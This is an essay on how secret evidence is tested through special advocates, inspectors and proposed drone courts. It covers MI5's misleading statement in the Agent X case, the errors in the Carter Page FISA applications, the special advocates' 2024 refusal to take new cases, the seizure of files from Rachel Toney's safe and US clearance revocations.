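Zubair Ahmad KC and Dominic Lewis, the special advocates for the BBC's interests, identified the weak point almost at once. On 13 February 2022 they asked for any notes of the conversations with De Simone. The government replied that there were none and treated their absence as evidence in its favour, reasoning that MI5 would have recorded any disclosure it made.

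The advocates said they were surprised and sent eleven questions. They asked whether Witness A had personally spoken to De Simone, how sure he was of his account, what searches MI5 had made, and whether the people who did speak to De Simone could make their own statements.

MI5's answers arrived on 24 February, after the hearing on the declaration and five days before the main hearing. MI5 said nobody had made notes, though Officer 2 later told investigators that he "almost certainly" had. It also said it had no policy of recording every call with a journalist, but its written policy required staff to record all contact with the media. It refused to obtain a statement from Officer 2 because it considered one neither necessary nor proportionate.

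De Simone could have exposed the answers immediately, but the exchange was closed and he saw none of it until March 2025. He had told the court in his own statement that Witness A's account did not match his recollection "in various respects", without listing them. The advocates might have sought permission to ask him what those respects were. Officials would have had little reason to block a question based only on what he had already said openly, but there was hardly any time.

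A blunter statement from De Simone in February 2022 might also have ended the matter, although a journalist may hesitate to repeat a confidential briefing. Sir Jonathan Jones, whom the government later appointed to review the affair, stressed that De Simone did not contradict MI5's account until November 2024. The judges were less critical, because he could not have known how much the government was relying on his silence.

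The advocates suspected the truth and asked about it directly, but had no way to check the reply. They could not search MI5's records or telephone De Simone. With more time, they could have asked the judge to call Officer 2 for cross-examination. That might have exposed him, or he might have repeated the false account in person.

### How the statement survived further checks

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the intelligence agencies, had the access that the advocates lacked. In August 2022 its inspectors were reviewing MI5's records on X when they found a document authorising Officer 2 to tell the BBC about him if necessary. Their draft report of February 2023 concluded that MI5 had told the BBC about him, and called the decision "extraordinary".

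MI5 denied the inspectors' conclusion, but Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, replied in December 2023 that the records still justified it. MI5 denied it again, at length, and the final report of March 2024 accepted the denial. According to De Simone, in *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, that report cited his own witness statement as confirmation that MI5 had not disclosed X's role, though the statement did not say so.

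Meanwhile Beth was suing MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal for failing to protect her from X. She wanted MI5 to admit, at least in private, that he had been its informant. MI5 relied on Witness A's statement and told the tribunal that no exception was possible. Sarah Hannett KC, counsel to the tribunal, had read the correspondence between IPCO and MI5 in the closed proceedings, but she thought she could not question IPCO's conclusion and did not pursue the point. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled for MI5, finding that it had gone to "extensive lengths" to neither confirm nor deny. The tribunal relied partly on Chamberlain's judgment, for which Witness A had supplied the evidence. MI5 used Witness A's statement again when Beth challenged the ruling in the High Court.

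When MI5 reassured IPCO, it relied on its earlier answers to the special advocates and the court, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Each body that accepted MI5's account gave the next one a reason to accept it. An agency that adds several layers of review to an automated recommendation could repeat this mistake, because four reviewers who read the same summary provide little more protection than one.

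### How the truth came out

In November 2024 De Simone told MI5 that the BBC planned to report what Officer 2 had said to him. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its whole account and invited him to produce evidence. On 13 December members of MI5's legal team went to the BBC's headquarters and listened to a recording. Five days later the government warned Chamberlain that part of its evidence might be wrong.

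MI5 then investigated internally, and Jones carried out his external review. Both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Neither had asked De Simone what was said in the calls, although he was the only other person on the line for most of them. He later produced further records showing that Officer 2 had discussed X in every substantial call and had departed from the usual policy for five other people as well.

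The special advocates had more success at this stage. MI5 gave the court an open version of Jones's report and assured the judges that it fairly reflected the closed one. Ahmad and Lewis asked for the closed report, and MI5 handed it over only after Chamberlain indicated that he would probably order disclosure. The open version had left out that IPCO had once correctly concluded that MI5 had told the BBC. The judges later commended the advocates, along with De Simone and the BBC, for bringing the affair to light.

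On 2 July 2025 a Divisional Court (a High Court panel, which here included the head of the judiciary) found that MI5 had misled the High Court, the tribunal, the special advocates and IPCO. It held that the earlier investigations were too flawed to rely on and asked IPCO to oversee a new one. It also laid down rules for corporate witness statements, in which one official speaks for an organisation. The official must state who supplied each fact, how confident that person was, and whether anyone had tested the account. The person who supplied the fact must also check the relevant passage. If Witness A had followed these rules, Chamberlain would have learned in January 2022 that the crucial sentence rested on Officer 2's memory of unrecorded calls from nineteen months earlier.

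The tribunal set aside its own ruling on 30 July and adopted the same rules. Singh also criticised MI5 for never mentioning its internal policies on NCND, which allowed exceptions, including private disclosure to a journalist. Beth's lawyers had asked for private disclosure, and MI5 had told them the policy was absolute. Many people in MI5 must have known of the internal policies, and knowing of them did not depend on anyone's memory of a phone call.

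Singh said the tribunal should consider asking the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) to make unannounced inspections in future cases. The tribunal had once asked IPCO to verify a police force's claim that it held no relevant information. Inspectors visited the force's offices, interviewed staff and went through the records themselves. An unannounced inspection would also leave no time to destroy documents.

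### The second investigation and the contempt ruling

Sir John Goldring, Leveson's deputy, led the new investigation. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* (2025) records that it sought out "a great many documents" that the courts had not received. Goldring's report, published on 16 July 2026, found that the officer who briefed De Simone had known throughout what he had done. Others in MI5 also knew, and let a false account become established. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further enquiries. MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone contributing to Witness A's evidence understood the duty of candour, and had not explained it to them.

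Goldring was much harsher than the earlier investigators. Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) reports his conclusion that one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies". Beth's lawyers add that the officer kept lying to later investigations, in the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ responds to inspectorate’s findings that MI5 ‘lied’ to courts*. Goldring also found that nobody had properly authorised the disclosure to De Simone, although the judges in 2025 had understood that Officer 2 had permission.

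MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation earlier in 2026, and the Home Secretary promised tighter oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). But on 3 November the High Court decided not to begin contempt proceedings against MI5, its Director General or any individual officer, because that would not be in the public interest. Police could still pass evidence of a criminal offence to prosecutors (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

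In *Spies and judges*, Green criticises the court's reasons. The judges said that a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism, that they were not well placed to test the evidence, and that MI5 might not be a legal entity that a court could hold in contempt. Green replies that courts fine charities and water companies even though this takes money from their work, and that testing evidence is what courts do. He accepts the court's point that judges could not simply adopt Goldring's findings when the people accused disputed them. That is a serious difficulty, but it leaves a gap, because the body that can read all the files cannot punish anyone and a court would have to establish the facts again before it could.

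### The Carter Page applications

The best-known American failure of this kind is the case of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser whom the FBI suspected of working with Russian intelligence. The FISA court approved surveillance of him in October 2016 and renewed it in January, April and June 2017, each time without an amicus.

Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, reported in December 2019 that the FBI's applications for secret court orders to surveil Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, contained at least 17 significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first application. His staff had examined more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred people.

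The FBI presented Page's Russian contacts as suspicious, but did not tell the court that he had been an approved contact of the CIA between 2008 and 2013, or that he had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents were funding. In January 2017 FBI staff interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted important parts of the reports. In its next two applications, the FBI told the court that the source had seemed truthful and cooperative, but left out the contradictions.

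An amicus who read only the applications could usefully have asked whether anyone had spoken to Steele's sources, or whether Page had ever helped an American agency. But a Justice Department lawyer did ask whether Page had helped an agency, before the first application. An FBI agent replied that Page's contact with the CIA was old and outside the scope of the case, although the CIA had sent the FBI a memo about that contact a few weeks earlier. When an FBI supervisor raised the matter again in June 2017, Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email from the CIA to describe Page as "not a source".

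The FBI might well have given an amicus the same answers. Without the underlying case files, an amicus would have been in the same position as Ahmad and Lewis, who asked a good question and got a false answer. With the files, an amicus could have compared the CIA's memo and the record of the January interview with what the FBI told the court. But the amicus would still have had to find a few pages in the records of a very large investigation, which is easier for an inspector with a team and many months than for one outsider with a deadline.

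### The audit of 29 other applications

Since 2001, the FBI had tried to prevent factual errors through its Woods Procedures, which required agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. After the Page report, Horowitz's staff checked how well this worked in 29 other applications from eight field offices.

Horowitz's auditors reported in March 2020 that the FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of the 29 applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or statements without adequate support, averaging about 20 per application. In September 2021 Horowitz's final report counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures. The Justice Department, after its own review, had told the court about 209 errors but considered only four material.

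The small number of material errors is somewhat reassuring, but the government decided which errors counted as material. The audit also compared the applications with their supporting files and did not search the wider investigations for facts that agents had left out. An agent could have a document to support every sentence in an application and still conceal one that undermined it. The audit therefore provides little evidence about omissions, which caused much of the harm in Page's case.

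### The polygraph in the Harkat case

Canada was already using special advocates when a similar omission came to light there. The intelligence service had relied on a human source in its case against Mohamed Harkat, whose later appeal led to the Supreme Court's ruling on minimum disclosure. The service gave the judge and the advocates a summary of its reasons for trusting the source, but left out an unfavourable polygraph result.

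In May 2009 the ministers' lawyers told the court about the test. The judge, Simon Noël, ordered the service to produce the source's file and made an exception to the usual protection for informants so that the special advocates could read it. After questioning the employees responsible, he concluded that they had not meant to mislead him but had undermined the court's process. He upheld the case against Harkat the following year.

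Polygraphs are unreliable, so the result did not show that the source had invented anything. But the service had used the test to assess its own source, and the advocates could not ask how it had interpreted the result because they did not know about the test. The second *Charkaoui* ruling, a year earlier, had opened up the service's records on the person named in a certificate, but the polygraph concerned the source's reliability, and the advocates had only a summary of the information about that.

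### Which remedies would have worked?

| Failure | What the reviewers relied on | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| MI5's statement about Agent X | One officer's account of unrecorded calls | A journalist's notes and recordings |
| The Carter Page applications | The FBI's own account of its investigation | An inspector who could read the files and interview staff |
| The source in the Harkat case | The service's summary of the source's reliability | A late disclosure by the government's lawyers |

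The target of a strike will rarely have a recording that contradicts an intelligence agency, and nobody will ask him for it beforehand. Disclosure after the strike won't help him either. Of the three methods, only the inspector's could be adapted to decisions about force, though neither Horowitz nor IPCO was reviewing such decisions.

Access to the files is not always enough. IPCO's inspectors found the document that pointed to the truth and reached the right conclusion, but abandoned it because MI5 kept denying it. A reviewer must also be able to question the people involved and contact witnesses outside the agency. IPCO could at least have recorded its disagreement in the final report, which would have given Hannett a reason to pursue the point in the tribunal.

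Making officials swear to their evidence has a more limited effect. Witness A signed a statement of truth and later said that he had honestly believed it. Officers had also sworn to the Carter Page applications, relying on what colleagues told them. In 2024 RISAA required the statement of facts in each FISA application to be sworn. The British rules for corporate statements seem more useful because they require each fact to be traced to the person who knows it. They would not stop a determined liar, but they would help an advocate work out whom to question.

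Penalties have been light. Clinesmith pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received twelve months' probation, and nobody at MI5 will face contempt proceedings. A court that finds a breach of candour can set aside its decision, as the tribunal did in Beth's case, but no one can undo a strike. The 2013 Act's sanctions for refusing to disclose evidence also do not help when nobody outside the agency knows the evidence exists.

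A rule about missing records might do more. In February 2022 MI5 had no notes of the calls to De Simone, and argued that this proved it had told him nothing. Carr and colleagues thought the lack of notes should have made MI5 less confident, not more. Someone deciding whether to approve a recommended strike could likewise disregard any claim the agency cannot trace to an original record or to a named person the challenger can question. No court has imposed such a rule on decisions about force, and agencies would object that some good intelligence reaches them without either.

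## Who controls the advocates' appointment, clearance and resources?

In the Agent X case, the Attorney General sought the injunction against the BBC and was also responsible for appointing the special advocates who opposed it. The advocates still pressed MI5 hard. But the government also decides who gets security clearance, pays the advocates, and owns the computers on which they write their closed submissions. Each of these gives it some power over lawyers whose job is to oppose it.

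### How an advocate gets a case

Barristers apply to join the Attorney General's panel of special advocates and must pass developed vetting, a demanding British security clearance that involves a long interview about their private lives and finances. The person excluded from the closed hearing normally chooses an advocate from the panel, and the Attorney General appoints that advocate.

At first, the government did not let excluded people choose their advocates. Chamberlain (2026) recounts in *Al-Libi v Home Office* that some of the men detained without trial under the 2001 Act distrusted advocates appointed by the government's legal advisers, and that a few refused to take part in their appeals. In 2005 a parliamentary committee recommended letting the excluded person choose, and the government agreed.

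The choice of advocate is subject to a "taint check", in which the body that holds the intelligence looks at her previous cases and can object to her appointment. If K.'s advocate has already read secret papers about the same banned group in an earlier case, she might accidentally reveal something from them when she first talks to him. The precaution is reasonable, but an advocate who knows the group's history is also more likely to notice what is missing from K.'s file.

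Ouseley accepted the check but did not think it was needed for every appointment. He wanted the law officers to run it, with brief reasons for any objection and a quick review. The UK Government replied that it needed to check every appointment, including an advocate's first one. It added that objectors already have to give reasons and that an agreed note explains how to settle disputes.

Once appointed, the advocate depends on the Special Advocates' Support Office (SASO), which opened in 2006. Its staff deliver closed papers, file her submissions and pass on messages. They work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents the government in these cases. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court rejected an argument that this arrangement made the procedure unfair. Lord Mance found that the office operated "for all practical purposes as a separate unit".

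The government also pays the advocates. Angus McCullough KC, the longest-serving of them, wrote in October 2023 that their pay scale had not changed since 2001. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reprints his remarks.

### What the advocates said they lacked

In June 2021 all the practising advocates made a joint submission to Ouseley's review. They complained that the government disclosed material late and that they had too little secure support, could not search past closed judgments, and had no practical way to call expert evidence.

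Late disclosure uses up the time an advocate needs for follow-up questions. Poor secure support also uses up her time, because she cannot take a closed file home or email a draft to a colleague. The problem was worst in Northern Ireland, where the government had not expected so many cases.

Closed judgments sometimes settle points of law that later advocates need to know. The courts kept paper copies in a library at the Royal Courts of Justice in London, but the government has conceded that the library did not help as much as intended. Lawyers on both sides still had to rely on people's memory of old cases. That probably favours the government, because it is involved in nearly every closed case, while an advocate knows only the cases she has worked on or heard about from colleagues.

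Experts are scarce because they need clearance too. Suppose K.'s advocate wants a specialist to examine the records that place his phone at the garage. If the records are closed, she has to find someone who understands them, has clearance or can get it in time, and is willing to give evidence against the government. Many people who already have both the clearance and the knowledge have worked for the agencies whose evidence she is disputing. The experts who gave evidence for the Afghans K, A and B are the exception in Ouseley's review. The shortage could matter more for an automated recommendation to use force, because some of the disputed points would concern software that few outsiders have seen.

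Ouseley concluded that the 2013 Act was achieving its aims and that most of the fears raised in Parliament had not come true. But he made 20 recommendations and marked some as urgent. One asked the law officers, the Government Legal Department, the Northern Ireland Office and SASO to "resolve urgently" what support the advocates needed, and asked the Ministry of Justice to make sure there was money for it. Another called for a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments, which the advocates could read securely where they worked.

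### The refusal to take new cases

Ouseley finished his review at the end of 2021. The government still had not responded by October 2023, when McCullough announced on UK Human Rights Blog that he would accept no new appointments until the government provided proper support. He kept his existing cases. A paper published the next month by the Society of Conservative Lawyers (2023) said he had revealed "a sorry state of affairs".

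Twenty-five special advocates, 16 of them King's Counsel, wrote to the Attorney General on 15 April 2024 that they could not "in good professional conscience" take new appointments. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland.

Ian Macdonald QC had resigned as a special advocate in 2004 for a different reason. He believed his presence gave false legitimacy to the indefinite detention of foreign suspects without trial, and more staff or a better library would not have changed his mind. The advocates of 2024 also thought closed procedures were unfair, but they were willing to keep working in them if the government stopped making the unfairness worse.

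Their refusal gave them some leverage because, if every advocate had joined it, the government could not have used its secret evidence in new cases. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg gave the example of a former civil servant suspected of leaking secrets. A judge had just made an order that might require special advocates, and the order could have no effect if none agreed to act.

But a refusal could harm the people the advocates were meant to protect. Without an advocate, K. might wait longer for his appeal. McCullough acknowledged this harm and said the decision was difficult because excluded people should be able to choose experienced advocates.

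### What the government accepted

The government responded on 29 May 2024, the last day before Parliament dissolved for a general election. It promised to propose rule changes, including wider use of written closed arguments by advocates and an easier way to agree messages to the excluded person. It also promised more training, an office for the advocates in Belfast, and databases containing summaries and full closed judgments.

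The government's offer on databases went beyond the summaries Ouseley had asked for, but it was more restrictive about where advocates could read the material. Ouseley wanted them to be able to read the summaries on secure devices at their own secure workplaces. The government expected to let them consult the databases only in the support office's secure premises in London and Belfast, so an advocate working in chambers would still have to travel to look up a ruling.

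Ministers rejected four recommendations outright. They refused to let advocates attend mediation, and they declined to write a new rule for adding a party who could be named only in closed proceedings because they thought judges already had that power. The other two recommendations concerned Northern Ireland. Ouseley wanted witnesses in closed hearings there to provide written statements well in advance, so that advocates had time to seek more disclosure and perhaps put further questions to the excluded person. The government answered that civil damages claims in Northern Ireland do not generally use such statements, and that closed witnesses were too rare to justify changing the whole system. It also doubted that amending the rules would do much to speed up cases about the Troubles, the decades of violence there.

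The government defended the system by citing Ouseley's favourable conclusions, and repeated its argument that closed procedures let judges hear claims that might otherwise be impossible to try. It also quoted the advocates' 2021 submission, which praised a "marked improvement" in their support since 2018 and called the office's service generally reliable. The quotation is fair but incomplete, because the same submission listed the problems that led most of its signatories to stop taking cases three years later.

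McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, called the government's response a profound disappointment. He objected that it set few dates or concrete steps and that officials had not consulted the advocates while writing it. Almost all the advocates on the list wrote to the Attorney General on 1 July. In their letter, which McCullough quotes, those already refusing new cases said they "remain of that position". The others said they might also refuse new cases, except for one who supported the complaints but did not plan to reconsider.

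### Has the refusal ended?

Richard Hermer KC, who became Attorney General after the election, had worked on many closed cases as a barrister. The Attorney General's Office's *AGO Ministers meetings (July to September 2025)* (2026) records that he met special advocates on 8 July 2025, but not what they discussed.

The government has carried out some of Ouseley's recommendations. The court rules now provide for an advocate's closed position statement, and the 2025 amendment changed the rule on communication. The annual reports include Ouseley's proposed table of cases and confirm that the courts have enough cleared staff. But the first report in the new format, which covered the year to June 2024, did not appear until February 2026. Ouseley had thought that even a six-month delay might be longer than the Act allows.

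He had also asked for an annex to each annual report listing which of the advocates' problems with support the government had solved. The Ministry of Justice's June 2026 report has no such annex and does not mention the databases or the Belfast office, so Parliament cannot tell from it whether the government has kept the promises that mattered most to the advocates.

The system kept operating despite the refusal. In *Al-Libi*, a damages claim by a Guantánamo Bay detainee, the government applied for a declaration the day it published its response to Ouseley. The claimant got both advocates he asked for, and the judge made the declaration within a week. In December 2024, in a dispute over the sale of a technology company, another judge made a declaration four days after the government applied.

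New advocates have also joined the panel. 1COR's *Jonathan Metzer appointed to Panel of Special Advocates* (2025) and Three Raymond Buildings' *Attorney General's Panel of Special Advocates* (2025) each announce a recruit from the latest round. Senior barristers still act as special advocates. The High Court's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026) names five in the dispute over the Afghanistan inquiry, three of them King's Counsel.

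This doesn't show that the 25 have changed their minds. Some of the advocates in these cases may never have signed the letter, and the group's last known public statement is still from July 2024. The government has found enough advocates without settling the dispute, which suggests that a partial refusal puts limited pressure on it.

### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

In January 2026, government staff emptied part of special advocate Rachel Toney's safe while she was out. Toney was one of the two advocates in *Al-Libi*, a case in which the claimant alleges that MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) supplied questions for the CIA to ask him in secret prisons when they knew or had reason to know that he was being tortured.

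Toney had previously acted as an advocate for Abu Zubaydah, another Guantánamo detainee with a similar claim, which settled in July 2025. She asked twice for someone to collect some of the closed files from that case, but nobody did. That autumn she used those files to argue that the government should disclose more in *Al-Libi*. The government's barristers discussed the earlier case with her and raised no objection. In December Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled in her favour on how widely the government had to search for documents.

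MI6 had wanted the Abu Zubaydah files back since August, but it pressed much harder once Toney was using them. She proposed keeping them until the next hearing, on 23 February, and said she might ask the judge for permission if the government disagreed. On 19 January an MI6 lawyer wrote that the service was considering referring her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. The next day an MI5 lawyer suggested also writing to the Attorney General, because advocates are "appointed at the AG's discretion".

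At 2.08 that afternoon a security officer from the Government Legal Department emailed Toney to say that staff would collect the files that day. She replied at 2.31 that she was out, asked for another date, and refused to let anyone remove notes that she or other advocates had written. The officer had already left and did not see her reply. He went to her chambers with a colleague from SASO and a member of the legal team defending the *Al-Libi* claim, and staff there let them in. They took the files, deleted a folder from her secure laptop, and briefly removed papers from her separate work as counsel to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

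The staff sealed the files in tamper-proof bags, and no government lawyer read them. When Toney was allowed to see her own notes three days later, security officers stayed in the room. One of them had told colleagues that she could have been prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to hand over the material. She got everything back after a hearing on 6 February.

Chamberlain found no unlawful search and declined to find that MI6 had acted for an improper purpose. He accepted that MI6 had genuine security reasons for objecting to Toney's use of the files. He also held that an advocate who wants to use closed documents from one case in another needs permission from the court or the party that supplied them. But Toney had proposed to ask for that permission, and he would have agreed. He found that there had never been any basis for suggesting she had acted improperly, and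 the government's barrister withdrew that suggestion only when Chamberlain asked about it directly.

The judge also criticised SASO for not resisting the demand to collect the files so urgently and without Toney. He called it "glaringly inappropriate" for someone from the opposing legal team to look through her safe. The head of the Government Legal Department apologised for a "collective failure" and ordered new guidance on handling closed papers. Chamberlain decided to wait until he had seen the guidance before deciding whether the court should do anything more.

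Nobody referred Toney to her vetting officer, but within two days the lawyers for two intelligence agencies had discussed her clearance, her professional standing and her appointment because she wanted to keep some papers for another month. She was one of the most experienced advocates on the panel, and the judge already knew the case. A less established advocate might have given up the papers.

### Clearance as a lever in the United States

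In the United States, the executive branch grants and withdraws security clearances, including lawyers', and judges have usually been reluctant to interfere. The leading case, *Department of the Navy v Egan* (1988), concerned a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy denied him clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not review the Navy's reasons. It wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that courts should hesitate to intervene unless Congress has told them to.

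In February 2025 President Donald Trump suspended the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted Trump. Over the next two months he issued orders against five other firms, including Perkins Coie, which in 2016 had hired the research company behind Christopher Steele's reports. In these orders he told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at the firms, restrict their access to government buildings, and review their clients' government contracts.

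One of the five, Paul Weiss, promised $40 million of free legal work for causes it shared with the administration, and the president withdrew the order against it. Several other firms made similar deals without waiting for orders against them. The other four firms with orders against them sued, and between May and June 2025 four federal judges in Washington permanently blocked the orders. One of the judges, John Bates, had advised Congress against a permanent advocate in the FISA court. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell held that *Egan* did not prevent her from ruling on the clearances, because the president had punished a whole firm for its clients and its views rather than assessing whether particular people could be trusted with secrets.

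In March 2025 the president ordered agencies to revoke access to classified information for several people by name, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. Judge Amir Ali blocked the order as it applied to Zaid that December, but left the government free to withdraw his clearance through its normal individual process. By then Zaid had spent nine months unable to read classified material for his clients.

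The government appealed the rulings. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court that it was dropping the four law firm cases, then reversed itself the next day. *Egan* left open how far judges can go when they suspect that the government is using clearance to punish a lawyer, and the appeals raise that question.

These lawyers were acting for clients, whereas the FISA court chooses its own amici. But an amicus must be eligible for access to classified information, so the government could in principle remove one without asking the court. The lower court rulings would help an amicus who could show retaliation by the government, but they would help less if the amicus's file contained a plausible individual reason for removing them, such as an undeclared foreign contact.

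### Protecting the challenger's independence

Courts and legislatures have tried several ways to make a cleared lawyer less dependent on the government.

| Protection | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A judge makes the appointment | Canada's special advocates | The Minister of Justice decides who is on the list |
| Fixed terms | Special advocates in the US Data Protection Review Court | The Attorney General decides whether to renew them |
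| Separate support and budget | SASO, in part | Its staff work for the department that represents the government |
| A judge reviews clearance decisions | The American rulings of 2025, in part | Review can take months |

Canada's immigration statute addresses the problem behind Britain's taint check. If the excluded person asks for a particular advocate, the judge must appoint that advocate unless doing so would cause unreasonable delay, create a conflict of interest, or risk accidental disclosure of secrets the advocate already knows. The Canadian government can raise the same objection as a British agency, but it has to persuade a judge. Britain could adopt this rule without changing who may join the panel.

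Fixed terms protect an advocate against dismissal in the middle of a difficult case. The Data Protection Review Court, which President Joe Biden created in 2022, hears complaints about American surveillance from people in Europe and other approved places. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appointment of Special Advocates*, its advocates serve for two years and cannot have worked for the executive branch in the two years before their first appointment. But the terms are renewable, so an advocate who wants another has a reason not to annoy the Attorney General. A single longer term would remove that incentive, though the court would lose people just as they became experienced.

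A separate budget would help with many of the complaints made in 2021 by letting SASO hire its own staff and pay for experts or a database without competing with the government's litigation team. It would have helped Toney less unless SASO had also been given sole control of her safe. Chamberlain thought that only people working for SASO should collect an advocate's papers and that the opposing side should never see her notes.

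Review of clearance decisions is the hardest to arrange, because an agency that has good reason to think a challenger is leaking secrets cannot wait for a hearing before cutting off her access. A judge could review the suspension within days and hear the agency's reasons in closed session. *Egan* leaves room for this in the United States, because it requires courts to defer only where Congress has not provided otherwise. In Britain, the Security Vetting Appeals Panel already hears appeals from officials and contractors who lose their clearance, but it can only make recommendations.

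Speedy review would not be enough if the case went ahead while the challenger was suspended, because the agency could suspend her just before a hearing and benefit even if a judge later restored her clearance. No law yet requires a cleared challenger for decisions about force. A rule that did would have to stop the agency from relying on its secret inputs until she returned or a replacement had read them.

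## Has secret evidence for the use of force ever been tested this way?

Courts and inquiries have examined secret evidence for lethal force, but mostly after the people it concerned were dead. Between about 2010 and 2015, American lawyers and politicians debated creating a court to review the evidence before a strike, and one proposal gave the target a security-cleared lawyer. Congress never created such a court. The best-known accounts of how the United States, Britain and Israel choose targets describe checks by officials, commanders and government lawyers, but not a security-cleared advocate who routinely argues the target's side before a strike. A government might use such an advocate in secret, though it would have good reason to publicize the safeguard.

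### Proposals for a court that would rule first

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials drew up lists of suspected terrorists whom the military or the CIA could kill. The simplest proposal for controlling the lists was a court modeled on the FISA court, in which government lawyers would apply in secret to a federal judge for permission to kill a named person. Senator Angus King thought such a court would be constitutional only if it dealt with American citizens, according to Truthout's *Debating a Court to Vet Drone Strikes*. William Banks, a law professor quoted in the same article, thought it would achieve little because "the target wouldn't be represented".

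Two other law professors, Amos Guiora and Jeffrey Brand, designed an Operational Security Court, staffed by sitting federal judges, that would meet this objection. The government would have to show that the target posed an imminent and significant threat, that it had a compelling reason to kill him, and that it could not capture him. A security-cleared lawyer would represent the target in his absence and cross-examine on the facts. If a threat was too urgent for a hearing, officials would file a sworn statement explaining why, and the judges would check afterwards whether the urgency had been real. In *Drone Courts*, Brand, Guiora and Barela called the plan "a starting point, not a final landing point".

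Neal Katyal, who had been acting Solicitor General under President Barack Obama, proposed a system of review without judges. *Neal Katyal on a Drone “National Security Court” Within the Executive Branch* (Goldsmith, 2013) explains that expert lawyers would argue both sides before a panel of the president's senior security advisers. The panel would give written decisions, which the president could override and the congressional intelligence committees could read.

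| Proposal | Who decides | Who argues for the target | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the FISA court | A federal judge | Nobody | Before the strike |
| Operational Security Court | Federal judges | A cleared lawyer | Before, except in emergencies |
| Court inside the executive branch | The president's advisers, subject to the president | A government-appointed expert | Before the strike |
| Damages claim | A federal judge | A cleared lawyer for the family | After the strike |

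The last row shows the alternative that Stephen Vladeck, the law professor who has also written about the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, proposed to Congress in February 2013. He became the most persistent critic of the other three.

### Can anyone judge a strike beforehand?

In *Drones and the War on Terror*, Vladeck (2013) argued that a judge could not sensibly decide in advance whether a threat was imminent or a capture feasible, because the answers depend on what is happening at the moment of the strike. He accepted that a judge could decide in advance whether a man belonged to an enemy group, since judges had been answering that question for years in cases about Guantánamo Bay prisoners.

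Jeh Johnson, who had recently left his post as the Pentagon's top lawyer, said much the same from experience. In *A “Drone Court”* (Johnson, 2013), he recalled seeing the feasibility of one capture change several times in a single night. He feared that officials would stop reconsidering if they had to go back to a judge after every change. He thought a judge who took the job seriously would need an office in the Pentagon and have to question intelligence officers at any hour about the weaknesses in their material.

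Brand and colleagues replied that if nobody can establish these things before a strike, nobody can be confident that the strike is necessary. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the questions are unanswerable, because whoever approves the strike has to answer them anyway. It is a less convincing argument for giving the job to a judge.

The two sides were partly talking about different decisions. Goldsmith points out that most of the proposals concerned adding a name to a list, which could take officials weeks or months. That would give a cleared lawyer time to ask whether the informant had a grudge or the phone had changed hands. The lawyer would have much less to offer on whether the man can be captured tonight.

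Vladeck's main legal objection was that a court would have no real dispute to decide. The US Constitution limits federal judges to actual disputes between opposing parties. Courts have excused the FISA court's one-sided hearings by comparing its orders to search warrants, which a suspect can challenge later, but a target who has been killed cannot challenge the order to kill him. In *Drone Courts*, Vladeck doubted that adding a security-cleared lawyer would solve the problem, because she could not tell the target about the case without revealing that he was a target, so she would be a public advocate and not really his lawyer.

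Guiora, Brand and Barela insisted that the lawyer would represent the target, despite the obvious handicap. They also thought it "macabre" to deny a hearing because the killing would leave nothing to try afterwards. British courts already accept a lawyer who protects a person's interests without being responsible to him, so the difficulty lies largely in American constitutional law. That difficulty would not stop a government from using a security-cleared challenger inside its own decision-making, as Katyal suggested.

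Vladeck and Johnson also doubted that Congress could make the president wait for a judge before defending the country. Any workable scheme would need an exception for emergencies, and Vladeck expected officials to use that exception in most cases. Chesney (2013), in *Drones and the War on Terror*, told the same congressional hearing that judges could constitutionally play a useful but narrow role when the target was American.

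### The risk of lending approval to killing

Vladeck worried most about the pressure on the judges. A judge who refused permission might be blamed for an attack that killed many Americans, whereas few people would hear about a mistaken approval. He expected judges to approve cases they doubted, and their approval would make the killings look more lawful than they were. The president's lawyers might also rely on those rulings to justify a wider programme.

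Johnson predicted that a drone court would grant almost every application and that newspapers would soon call it a rubber stamp. Goldsmith thought the FISA court's low refusal rate was weak evidence that it was a rubber stamp, since officials who expect questions may never submit their worst cases. Nobody can settle whether a drone court would be one, because none has existed.

Johnson raised another problem that would apply to any special protection for named people or citizens. A strike may target a training camp or a lorry full of explosives, and the people there may be unidentified. If identifying someone triggers an extra hearing, the operators have a reason to avoid doing it.

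Johnson's experience offers some support for a challenger inside government. He recalled that Harold Koh, a human rights scholar who became the State Department's legal adviser in 2009, had full access to the counterterrorism operations and made him and others "work a lot harder". But Koh was not assigned to oppose strikes, and Johnson's recollection does not show that Koh prevented any. Goldsmith thought that lawyers from different departments already disagreed enough that Katyal's plan would be only a small improvement.

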